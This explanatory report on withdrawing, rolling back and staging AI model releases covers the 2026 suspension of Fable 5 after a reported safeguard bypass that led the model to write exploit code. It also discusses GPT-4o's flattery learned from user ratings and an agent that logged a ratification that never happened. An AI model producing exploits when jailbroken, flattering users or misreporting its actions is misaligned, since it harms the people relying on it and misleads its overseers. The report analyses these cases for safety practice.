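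Executives' personal wealth seems to matter too. In the United States, the company usually decides when to recall a medical device, not the regulator. The University of Illinois describes a study of 2,144 device recalls by 50 listed companies between 2002 and 2015, which found that a 2% increase in the percentage of shares the chief executive owned was associated with a 26-day delay. Companies whose chief executives own a lot of stock may differ in other ways, but the correlation fits the idea that people with more to lose wait longer.

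Waiting an extra three weeks nearly doubled the average stock market penalty, and the effect was concentrated in recalls for severe defects. An earlier study, *Product Recalls in the Medical Device Industry*, found no significant market penalty overall for recalls between 2002 and 2005. Executives may therefore be delaying recalls to avoid a loss that is either small or made larger by the delay.

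Some delays have causes other than a wish to avoid costs. *Moore School research finds more severe product issues typically delay recalls* (Vath, 2017) describes a study in which carmakers took longer to recall cars with more severe defects. Under the decision rule, they should have recalled these cars sooner, since a more severe defect means a larger H. Satish Jayachandran, one of the researchers, suggests that nobody wants to admit to a serious problem, and that serious problems take longer to investigate. The study also found that more reputable brands recalled faulty cars sooner, so concern for reputation can speed up a recall as well as delay it.

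Waiting can also make a recall cheaper. *The decision to recall* describes an experiment with 167 managers at a large medical device company. Today's Medical Developments (2018) reports that some managers hesitated to recall a product until they understood the root cause, because that knowledge can reduce the cost. An AI developer has the same reason to wait, because removing a capability may be enough once the developer knows which layer has failed. The managers were also less likely to recall a device if doctors could spot the defect before using it. A developer that expects its customers to catch a model's mistakes could be similarly reluctant to withdraw it.

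Withdrawals of medicines have often come very late. In *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015) identified 95 drugs that manufacturers or regulators had withdrawn because of deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 38% left the market within a year of the first reported death, but 47% stayed on it for more than two years. Reports of deaths came sooner for newer drugs, but the time from report to withdrawal did not get shorter over six decades.

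Onakpoya and colleagues say that market share and profit would influence manufacturers' attitude to withdrawal, but they did not measure this. Weak evidence is another possible cause of the delays, since 83% of the withdrawals were based on reports of individual cases, which seldom prove that a drug caused a death. Onakpoya and colleagues propose suspending a drug during the investigation. The makers of natalizumab, a treatment for multiple sclerosis, withdrew it after reported deaths and later brought it back with safeguards.

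### The late grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia after faulty flight-control software repeatedly pushed its nose down. The following month, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned in an internal analysis that the flaw could cause a crash every two or three years, according to International Business Times. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people. China grounded the model on 11 March, the European regulator on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. Perez notes that the FAA was the last of the world's main aviation regulators to act.

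So the FAA had a rough figure for H four months before it acted. Its estimate implied about 60 to 90 deaths a year, assuming each future crash killed as many people as these two did on average. A US House committee later wrote that Boeing and the FAA had "gambled with the public's safety" after the first crash. Good Morning America reports that the committee blamed weak oversight, corporate pressure, a lack of transparency and design failures.

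The cost of grounding a new aircraft may have been part of that pressure, but Fortune (2020) reports that Boeing and regulators had approved the design on the assumption that pilots would recognise a malfunction and override it within seconds. An official who believed that could have thought the MAX was safe enough to fly even if grounding it had cost nothing. The FAA's position as the regulator of an American manufacturer also made little difference to when it grounded the MAX, since it acted only two days after China. All the main regulators had failed to act for months after the first crash.

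In a similar case from banking, Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that the Swiss bank regulator had concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. They do not show whether the cost of acting held the regulator back.

### Fast withdrawals of heavily used systems

Heavy use does not always delay action. OpenAI began rolling back GPT-4o three days after the April 2025 update reached all users, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on the day the US government ordered it to restrict access. Perez describes a December 2023 US recall of two million Teslas for a fault in their driver-assistance software. Tesla sent the cars a software update that added warnings and restrictions, and all of them stayed in use.

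The decision rule can explain much of this speed. OpenAI had the previous version ready, and Tesla could change its software without taking anyone's car away, so C was low in both cases. Fable 5 had very many users, but it had been public for only three days, so businesses had had little time to build on it. Defying the government's order would also have had consequences.

Regulators have sometimes acted despite a very high cost. The FAA grounded every Boeing 737 MAX in the United States within three days of the second crash, before investigators had established the cause, and didn't lift the order until November 2020. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil rig blowout, the US Interior Department stopped deepwater drilling for six months. When a court blocked that order as too broad, the department issued another with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies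 later went bankrupt.

Both orders followed a disaster that left little doubt about the danger. When p is close to one, even a large C is no longer a reason to wait. Withdrawal cost should matter most while a warning is still uncertain. Outsiders seldom learn of a decision to keep a model running at that stage, so public records probably miss many cases in which cost prevented a withdrawal.

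## What happened when Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were suspended in June 2026?

The public record of Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is unusually full. It includes statements from both sides, the wording of the order and a developer's log of the cutoff. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the suspension as the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day).

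### Three days in service

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model but had different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its classifiers diverted requests related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

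Anthropic warned at launch that Fable 5 would probably never resist every jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards). *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company therefore set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. According to WaveSpeed, an AI vendor, Anthropic said at launch that the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

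Other companies immediately added Fable 5 to their products. GitHub (2026) offered it in Copilot, its coding assistant, on launch day, but business customers could use it only if an administrator switched it on.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, were testing Fable 5 that week and found a way past its safeguards. The model then pointed out vulnerabilities in software and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding during a White House call on another subject. Officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models, but the order that followed covered only Anthropic's.

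### How long the shutdown took

The 90 minutes that Anthropic reportedly had to act probably began with a phone call, before the government's letter arrived. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at Anthropic who said that the government called at 1pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic let that deadline pass, and the letter arrived almost three hours later, at 5:21pm Eastern Time according to the company's statement. If the 90 minutes had started with the letter, they would have ended at 6:51pm, but users still had Fable 5 at nine that evening.

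Two status notices help show what happened during the rest of the evening. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) preserves Anthropic's notice, and its *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) preserves the one from Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The programmer Simon Willison also ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute until it stopped answering.

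| Eastern Time, 12 June | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00pm | The government phones and sets a 90-minute deadline | Axios |
| 5:21pm | The letter arrives | Anthropic |
| 8:50pm | Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended both models | IsDown |
| 9:01pm | Fable 5 still works in Anthropic's apps | Willison |
| 9:26pm | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access in all regions | IsDown |
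| 9:57pm | Last successful request through the API | Willison |
| 9:59pm | First failed request | Willison |

Anthropic shut the models down about four hours and 40 minutes after the letter, or nine hours after the phone call. Willison's log covers only one account, but Axios also puts the cutoff at about 10pm. The GPT-4o rollback took roughly five times as long as this shutdown, but OpenAI had to replace the model with another version, while Anthropic only had to refuse requests.

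According to a lawsuit described in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, the 90-minute deadline ran from the order. If so, Anthropic would have missed it by about three hours. The deadline more likely ran from the phone call, because Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* also cites a source who says it was given in the first call. Both sources who mention the call are on Anthropic's side. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours early that Friday trying to get the company to pull the model, so the two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had.

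### Why an order about foreign nationals stopped everyone

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. Its central demand, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), was that Anthropic obtain a licence before providing either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person", wherever they were. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company did not comply.

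US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export", so the order covered a French engineer in San Francisco as well as one in Paris, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have satisfied it. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

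Business customers made it harder to identify users' nationality. A patient's question to Larkfield's support desk reaches the developer under Larkfield's account, and neither company knows the patient's nationality. Limiting access to a list of American firms would not have been enough either. Legion, a legal software company in San Jose, has Canadian developers who work from Canada.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the department had not previously treated remote use of cloud software as an export. Anthropic therefore had little reason to build a nationality check in advance.

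### What users met

Anthropic's API returned an error that Fable 5 was unavailable and recommended Opus 4.8, but did not switch customers to another model automatically. Any program that could not handle the error stopped. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that developers found automated work frozen mid-task and that companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. GitHub removed Fable 5 from every version of Copilot that day and kept the other Claude models. Netlify, a web-hosting company, posted its notice of failing requests more than six hours after Willison's cutoff, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026).

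Some intermediaries switched models for their customers. According to *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (Spiro, 2026), Cosmic, which sells content-management software, moved every agent that used Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 with no downtime. Spiro was advertising Cosmic's product, and an agent that keeps running may still do worse work. When Fable 5 returned, those agents stayed on Opus 4.8 until customers changed them back.

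Opus 4.8 began producing more errors than usual about four minutes after Willison lost access to Fable 5. The problem lasted 12 minutes, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). A rush of users from Fable 5 could have overloaded Opus 4.8, but IsDown (2026) lists six other incidents with the model in the previous two weeks, so the timing may be a coincidence.

The most detailed account of the disruption comes from Gene Kim, who writes about keeping large software systems running. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, Kim used a group of AI agents to manage messages, a calendar and a personal archive, with code spread over about 50 repositories. A friend had said that Fable 5 would go away in ten days, but the cutoff came when Kim had spent one day preparing. Two of the agents fell back to Opus 4.8 in the middle of a conversation.

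Almost none of the resulting faults produced an error message. One agent kept signing its log entries as Fable all day. Another recorded a ratification that never happened, and the monitoring dashboard stayed green. Gene Kim switched off the scheduled jobs by hand, but one still ran at 3 a.m.

Opus 4.8 also struggled with tools that Fable 5 had built. The main tool's help message was out of date and listed a working command as missing. Opus 4.8 read the message and stopped, whereas Fable 5 had checked the source code and run the command anyway. Gene Kim had the system stable again within a few hours, mainly because Fable 5 had already written most of a draft manual.

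### How much dependence can build up in three days?

Gene Kim's trouble is surprising because the model had been public only since Tuesday. A model that writes software can create dependence much faster than prompt tuning does, because the tools it builds may work well only with an equally capable model. Few users were in that position, though, and even Kim lost only an evening. Some weeks later, moving much of the same work to an OpenAI coding tool took almost no effort.

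Legion claimed a larger loss. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that the company sued the government on 23 June. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* quotes its complaint that every further day under the order disrupted its product and operations. As the plaintiff, Legion had a reason to describe the damage as serious, and it could have used Fable 5 for at most three days before the cutoff.

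Most businesses that lost Fable 5 went back to the models they had used the week before, all of which were still running. The suspension therefore provides little evidence about how disruptive it would be to withdraw a model that customers have relied on for a year, and none about losing all of a provider's models at once.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

Lutnick's letter gave no reasons, so the government's case comes mostly from unnamed officials. They believed the bypass gave anyone who could use Fable 5 access to Mythos's hacking abilities. One told Axios that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos, which would explain why the order applied only to Anthropic.

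Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked that access without any such threat. Officials say Anthropic dismissed their warning on the Friday. One told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours," according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

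A source close to Anthropic gave a different account, saying that the company never refused to fix the problem and that the first call contained no details. Anthropic had told the government about the planned launch several times without hearing an objection. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) cites people close to the matter who said that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved its launch.

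In later tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. If those results are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not get from other models, and suspending Fable 5 prevented very little harm.

Anthropic ran the tests behind that conclusion itself, and it had a large financial stake in the result because it was preparing to go public at a time when investors valued it at more than $900 billion. Its view has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the findings, though Anthropic had shown her the report. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards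 and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined its old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

Officials had their own reasons to defend a drastic order, and some had been feuding with Anthropic for months. Anthropic has the better case on the bypass itself, because it named the models it tested and Perez notes that the government disclosed no specific national-security finding. The government has a stronger case about that Friday afternoon, when it had a worrying report from a major cloud company and mainly Anthropic's word that the problem was minor. Stopping a three-day-old model while someone checked would have caused fairly little disruption. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, even Zvi Mowshowitz, who concluded that there had been no jailbreak, thought Anthropic should have taken the model down when asked.

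That argument supports a pause of a few days better than one of nearly three weeks. It also depends on what the government wanted fixed. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials insisted on safeguards nobody could bypass. No model could stay on the market under that standard if, as many security experts say, no developer knows how to build such safeguards.

### The security experts' letter and allied governments

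On Sunday 14 June, a group of cybersecurity executives and researchers published an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions and to assess AI risks openly in future. Bracy counted nearly 80 signatories, and Stan (2026) counted about 100 in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*. By the end of the week there were more than 170, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). The signatories included Moussouris and Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook.

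The signatories argued that the order had taken the best models from people who defend computer networks, while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. They also wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". This weakens their first point, because if other models are nearly as good, attackers gain little from Fable 5 but defenders also lose little without it. The letter makes a stronger case that the order lacked justification than that it harmed defenders.

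Allied governments cared more about how suddenly Washington could cut them off than about the bypass. Britain asked for an exemption and the US refused, according to DW. At that week's G7 summit in France, President Emmanuel Macron said that France would not buy models that could be switched off overnight. Bergen and Nussbaum report in *Trump’s Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies* that the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced on 16 June that the civil service would adopt a tool based on models from Mistral, a French developer. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying too heavily on certain models.

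France had probably planned the change already, since a government can hardly choose and prepare a tool for its whole civil service in four days. The suspension still gave Lecornu a good argument for it, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, reported a "huge" amount of new interest. This loss of business affects American AI companies in general, including those whose models kept running. An official who considers only the work that Fable 5's users lost would overlook this part of the harm from the withdrawal.

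Investors seem to have expected a short interruption. The finance professor Jay Ritter told DW that a prediction market gave an 85% chance of Anthropic announcing its share sale before November, and that this figure had barely changed during the week.

### The return

Anthropic restored Mythos 5 before Fable 5, although Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a set of trusted partners from the licence requirement, and Anthropic restored the model to US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Mayer Brown notes that the exemption included foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic, so nobody had to check each employee's nationality. Exempting a short list of vetted organisations could not have restored Fable 5 in the same way, because that model was meant for the general public.

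Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. In the announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would end up in the wrong hands. In exchange, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government and help develop standards for future models. It also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable new models and a share of its computing power for their research.

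Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) confirmed its return by early that afternoon, about eighteen and a half days after the cutoff. The model had been offline roughly five times as long as it had been available.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, says CAISI confirmed that figure, but Anthropic says only that CAISI judged the safeguards to be strong. The figure applies to one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one.

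The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Users are notified when Fable 5 blocks a request, and Opus 4.8 answers instead. The change removed part of Fable 5's capability and affected programmers most.

The terms of access also changed after the suspension. Several paid plans had been due to include Fable 5 at no extra charge until 22 June. When the model returned, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, and then had to buy credits. Customers using Fable 5 through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft had to wait longer, because Anthropic restored its own services first and promised only to reconnect the cloud platforms as quickly as possible.

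## How far does releasing a model in stages limit the damage?

Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public on its first day, so the suspension three days later cut off everyone who had started using it. In a staged rollout, the developer first gives a new version to a small share of users, then to more as it passes checks. If a fault appears early, only that small share of users will encounter it and have to go back to the old version.

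Staged release comes from ordinary software. Engineers call the users who get the new version first the canary, and those who stay on the old version the control. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report that the navigation app Waze estimated canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. That estimate is for ordinary software, whose faults are easier to spot than a model's bad advice.

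### From internal use to full release

Suppose the developer of Larkfield's model has finished a new version. The developer's staff use it first in their daily work. They catch obvious faults and can describe them well, but few of them will ask it about chest pain in an eighty-year-old.

The next stage is a test on copied traffic. The developer's servers send each real request to both versions, users receive only the old version's answer, and engineers compare the two answers. This works well for single questions. In a longer conversation, the patient's next message responds to what the old version wrote, so engineers cannot see how the conversation would have gone with the new version. Agents are even harder to test this way, because two copies of a request to cancel an appointment could cancel two appointments. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers who run large services,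 warns that even simulated requests to a billing system might charge real customers. The developer can give the new version imitation tools, but that makes the test less realistic.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, measured what such checks add, using a simulated robot that handles objects. Over six rounds of upgrades, running new versions in the background revealed 40% of the regressions that isolated tests had missed. When the robot installed every upgrade unchecked, the rate of unsafe activations reached 60% by the last round. Staged checks kept that rate at zero but lowered the share of tasks the robot completed from 72.9% to 67.4%. However, a simulated robot has far fewer ways to go wrong than a chatbot with millions of users.

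The developer then gives the new version to a small share of live users, perhaps 1%. Each user should stay on one version, because if requests were assigned individually, one version's reply would shape the question that the other has to answer. Google also advises running the stage long enough to include busy hours and at least one complete unit of work, which means at least three days for an agent that spends three days on a task.

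Engineers compare the old and new versions over the same hours. For a model, they might track errors, response times, refusals, complaints and the share of answers that safety classifiers flag. Google suggests using no more than about a dozen measures, because each one can raise a false alarm. If twelve independent measures each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, 46% of harmless releases will trigger at least one false alarm.

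If the comparison looks good, the developer increases the share of users, say to 5%, then 25%, then everyone. The smallest stage can reveal obvious problems such as crashes, and the larger stages provide enough data to detect subtler ones. The developer should also decide beforehand which results will trigger a reversal, because a rule written in advance is harder to argue away once a launch date is near. A simple rule might have the servers return everyone to the old version and alert an engineer if the new version's rate of flagged answers exceeds the old version's by a set margin.

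### Why the old version has to stay in service

The old version serves everyone outside the canary, so the developer can compare the two versions over the same period. A developer that replaced the old version completely could only compare this week with last week. Google considers that risky because people use a service differently at weekends and on working days. Demand also changes with the seasons. Larkfield's triage line would get more calls about coughs in January, whichever model answered them.

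Keeping the old version running also makes reversal fast, because the developer only has to redirect requests to servers that are already working. Google describes keeping a full second copy of the system ready, which takes twice the computing resources and is expensive for a large model. A developer can save money by moving servers from the old version to the new one as the new version's share of requests grows, but then a reversal late in the rollout takes longer. Even with preparation, a reversal can fail. In the robot simulation, it succeeded in 79.8% of the cases where a new version's behaviour drifted after activation.

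A working old version also lets the developer act on weaker warnings. In the earlier example, a faulty model would do $100 million of damage a day, and withdrawing it was worthwhile if the chance of a fault was above 20%. If only 1% of users have the new version, the damage and the cost of withdrawal both fall a hundredfold, so the threshold stays at 20%. But these users can return to the old version at once. If together they lose only $10,000 a day of improvements by going back, the threshold drops to 1%, and the developer can reverse the release before investigating.

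### The arithmetic of exposure

The harm a faulty version does before the developer reverses it is roughly

users exposed × harm rate × time to detection,

where the time should include the reversal itself. In Google's example, a new version fails on 20% of requests. Released to everyone, it spoils a fifth of the service. Released to 5% of traffic, it raises the overall failure rate by only one percentage point. Engineers who watch only the overall rate might take that for ordinary noise, so they have to measure each version separately.

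Dangerous answers from a model are usually much rarer. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day, a new version does serious harm in 1 of every 100,000, and users or staff recognise and report only 1 in 20 of the harmful cases.

| Share on the new version | Harmful cases per day | Recognised cases per day | Chance of noticing any in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
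| 1% | 10 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 5% | 50 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 50 | almost certain |

At a 1% release, the new version harms about 10 people a day instead of 1,000, but on most days nobody notices. A developer that waits only one day before widening the release has a 61% chance of missing the fault completely. It would have to wait six days for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

Releasing a model to a smaller share of users reduces the harm that occurs after the first recognised case, but not before it. Since people recognise one case in 20, about 20 harmful cases occur on average before one is recognised, which takes two days at 1% and less than half an hour at full release. If the developer then needs three more days to investigate and reverse the release, another 30 people are harmed at 1%, compared with 3,000 at full release. In total, the staged rollout harms about 50 people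 and the full release about 3,020.

Even this example is optimistic, because it assumes that the old version never causes the same harm. If the old version causes it in 1 of every 200,000 conversations, the developer has to notice that the rate has doubled, from one recognised case every four days to one every two days. At a 1% share, that would take about five weeks if the developer accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the increase.

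### GPT-4o: the tests measured the wrong thing

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o went through several of these steps and still reached everyone. Its scores on the company's standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, preferences and usage. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported flattery, and the release process included no test for it. OpenAI launched the update because of the good results, despite the testers' unease, and later called that "the wrong call".

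The trial failed partly because it measured the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users that the update had used as an additional training signal. A model trained to please users will do well on that measure, so a larger or longer trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

OpenAI began the general rollout of the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday, so it had little time to learn from the first users before the update reached everyone else. It finished rolling the update back on Tuesday, so some users had the flattering version for about five days. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If OpenAI had limited the update to 1% of users over that weekend, it would have reached about 5 million people at most. But a group that size would also have sent fewer complaints,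 and it was partly user feedback that alerted OpenAI to the problem.

The company has since promised to block launches over problems such as deception or flattery, even when user trials look good. It also added tests for flattery and planned to occasionally let volunteers try models early. The promise to let testers' judgement stop a launch is the most useful change, because it would have applied to the April update even though nobody had thought to test for flattery.

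### Claude: a small fault that grew for weeks

In August 2025, bugs in the systems that run Claude began to make some of its answers worse. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reports that the first bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August. Its impact grew from 29 August, and it lasted until 4 September. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes it as a routing error that affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.

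For its first 24 days, the fault affected only a small share of requests, much as it would have in a canary stage, though nobody had planned a staged rollout. The small share did not help, because Anthropic did not find the cause in that time. A fault affecting 1% of requests for 30 days spoils as many answers as one affecting 30% for a single day.

Two other bugs made the first harder to find. One corrupted answers from Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 in late August, and the other affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and the bugs caused different symptoms at different rates on each, so users' complaints didn't point to a single cause. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted it took too long to notice the problems. Detailed reports from users helped Anthropic isolate the bugs.

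In response, Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests in more places. Testing in more places matters because a fault can be too small to notice in an average over all servers but obvious on the machines that have it. Google advises separating results by model version, but the version had not changed here, so Anthropic would also have had to separate them by type of chip and by the route each request took.

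### CrowdStrike: reverted in 78 minutes, broken for days

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024 it sent customers a file describing new attack patterns, and machines that loaded the file crashed. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and reverted it at 05:27. Machines that connected after that were safe. Many that had already crashed could not stay running long enough to download the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. About 99% of the Windows machines were back online by 29 July.

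CrowdStrike released new versions of its main program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company sent attack-pattern files to everyone at once, because it wanted to respond quickly to new threats. Customers who had stayed a version behind could therefore still receive the faulty file.

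The fault had been in the program since February. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the new type of file defined 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20. A stress test and four earlier files caused no trouble because none of them needed a specific value in the last field, but one of the patterns sent on 19 July did. The earlier successes were therefore little evidence that the next file was safe, but releasing that file briefly to a few machines would have revealed the fault immediately. CrowdStrike now sends such files to progressively larger groups, with a waiting period after each, and lets customers choose when to receive them.

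Small changes by AI developers, such as those behind the Claude Code trouble in spring 2026, can reach everyone faster than a new model would. They need to be released in stages too, though the stages may have to be short when a change closes a security hole. A developer that runs the model on its own servers has one advantage over CrowdStrike, because it can reverse a change for every user without anyone having to repair their machines.

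### GPT-5.6: twenty companies first

On 26 June, two weeks after the suspension of Fable 5, OpenAI opened a preview of its GPT-5.6 models to around 20 selected companies. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release over security concerns, with the government approving access customer by customer. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each company, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) mentions only that OpenAI had shared their participation with the government. Perez points out that the delay rested on voluntary agreements, not on a legal power to block the release.

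OpenAI used the preview to test whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether ordinary customers could still get their work done. It objected to making government control of access the long-term default, arguing that such control keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. On 9 July it made the models generally available. *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push* (Tarre, 2026) lists ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API among the places where customers could use them.

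A chosen group provides different evidence from a random 1% of users. Twenty vetted companies can show whether safeguards obstruct normal work, but they include few teenagers in distress and presumably no criminals. The main benefit of the preview was that if someone had found a serious bypass in those 13 days, OpenAI could have withdrawn the models and disrupted only around 20 customers, who knew they were using a preview. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 bypass within three days of launch, so a similar preview might well have revealed it before the public had the model.

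### Harms that a staged rollout misses

Some harms take longer to appear than any practical stage lasts. A user may come to depend on a chatbot over months, nurses who rely on a model can lose their skills over years, and attackers may not find a security hole in model-written code until long after release. A developer could keep a small group on the old version for some months after the full release and compare them with other users, but it would have to pay to run both models and deny that group the improvements.

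The exposure arithmetic also holds only if harm grows in proportion to the number of users. That is a reasonable assumption for bad medical advice, but not when a single user could do enormous damage. A release to one percent of 500 million users still reaches 5 million people, and if the model would help someone make a biological weapon, one malicious person among them might be enough. For such dangers, the developer has to find the fault before any public release or give access only to people it has vetted.

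An attacker who finds a jailbreak during a small release also has good reason to keep it secret until everyone has the model. Developers therefore learn more about accidents than about attacks from a random sample of users. Before the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to have its own models search for jailbreaks that work across many prompts. This kind of search doesn't depend on attackers revealing themselves, though it can miss what a creative person would try.

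### The pressure to release to everyone

Each extra week at the 1% stage keeps a better product from the other 99% of customers, who may buy a rival's instead. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) reports that users spent a weekend hyping the most powerful GPT-5.6 model, and that the public launch would intensify competition days after Fable 5's return. Under that kind of pressure, a developer will find it easier to shorten a stage in which nobody has reported harm than to explain why it is still waiting.

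A slow release can also cause harm. Suppose the old version harms 1,000 people a day and the new one would harm 500. Each day the developer holds the new version at 1% of users, about 495 more people are harmed than under a full release. A version that fixes a known danger should therefore go through its stages faster than one that adds a convenience.

Gradual release remains normal practice despite the competition. OpenAI's *GPT-6.1 Terra in ChatGPT Work, Codex, and the API* (2026) describes a gradual rollout to ChatGPT Work and Codex accounts in October 2026. In the API, OpenAI released the model under its own name, so business customers could decide when to switch.

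Larkfield could use that freedom to run a staged rollout of its own, but it has too few patients to detect rare faults this way. Suppose its triage line takes 2,000 calls a day and the new model makes a dangerous mistake in 1 of every 1,000. If Larkfield sent 5% of calls to the new model, the model would make about one such mistake every ten days, and staff might not recognise it. Larkfield could learn more, without putting patients at risk, by running a month of recorded calls through the new model and having a nurse read every case in which it disagrees with the old one. The new model would make about 60 dangerous mistakes in that many calls.

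## Can one product, customer group or capability be cut off alone?

A staged rollout protects people only while most are still on the old version. Once everyone has the new one, a developer that finds a fault can still avoid disrupting most users if it can stop only the faulty part. This requires isolation, which means running products, customer groups or capabilities so that one can stop while the others continue. Microsoft advises companies to have at least one containment measure that staff can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without knowing the cause. Developers need to build in isolation beforehand, because an hour is enough time to turn off a feature but not to rewrite software that can only stop as a whole.

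### One switch or three at Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield's triage line takes 2,000 calls a day, its support desk answers 6,000 questions, and 40 programmers use its coding tool. All three products send their requests under one API key, the code that identifies Larkfield to the developer. If the triage line starts rating chest pain as less urgent than it is, the developer can't tell which requests come from that line, so it can stop them only by cutting off the support desk and the coding tool too.

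If each product had its own key and its own off switch, either company could stop the triage line without stopping the other products. Larkfield could also write a rule that transfers callers to a nurse if they mention chest pain, which might affect 100 calls a day.

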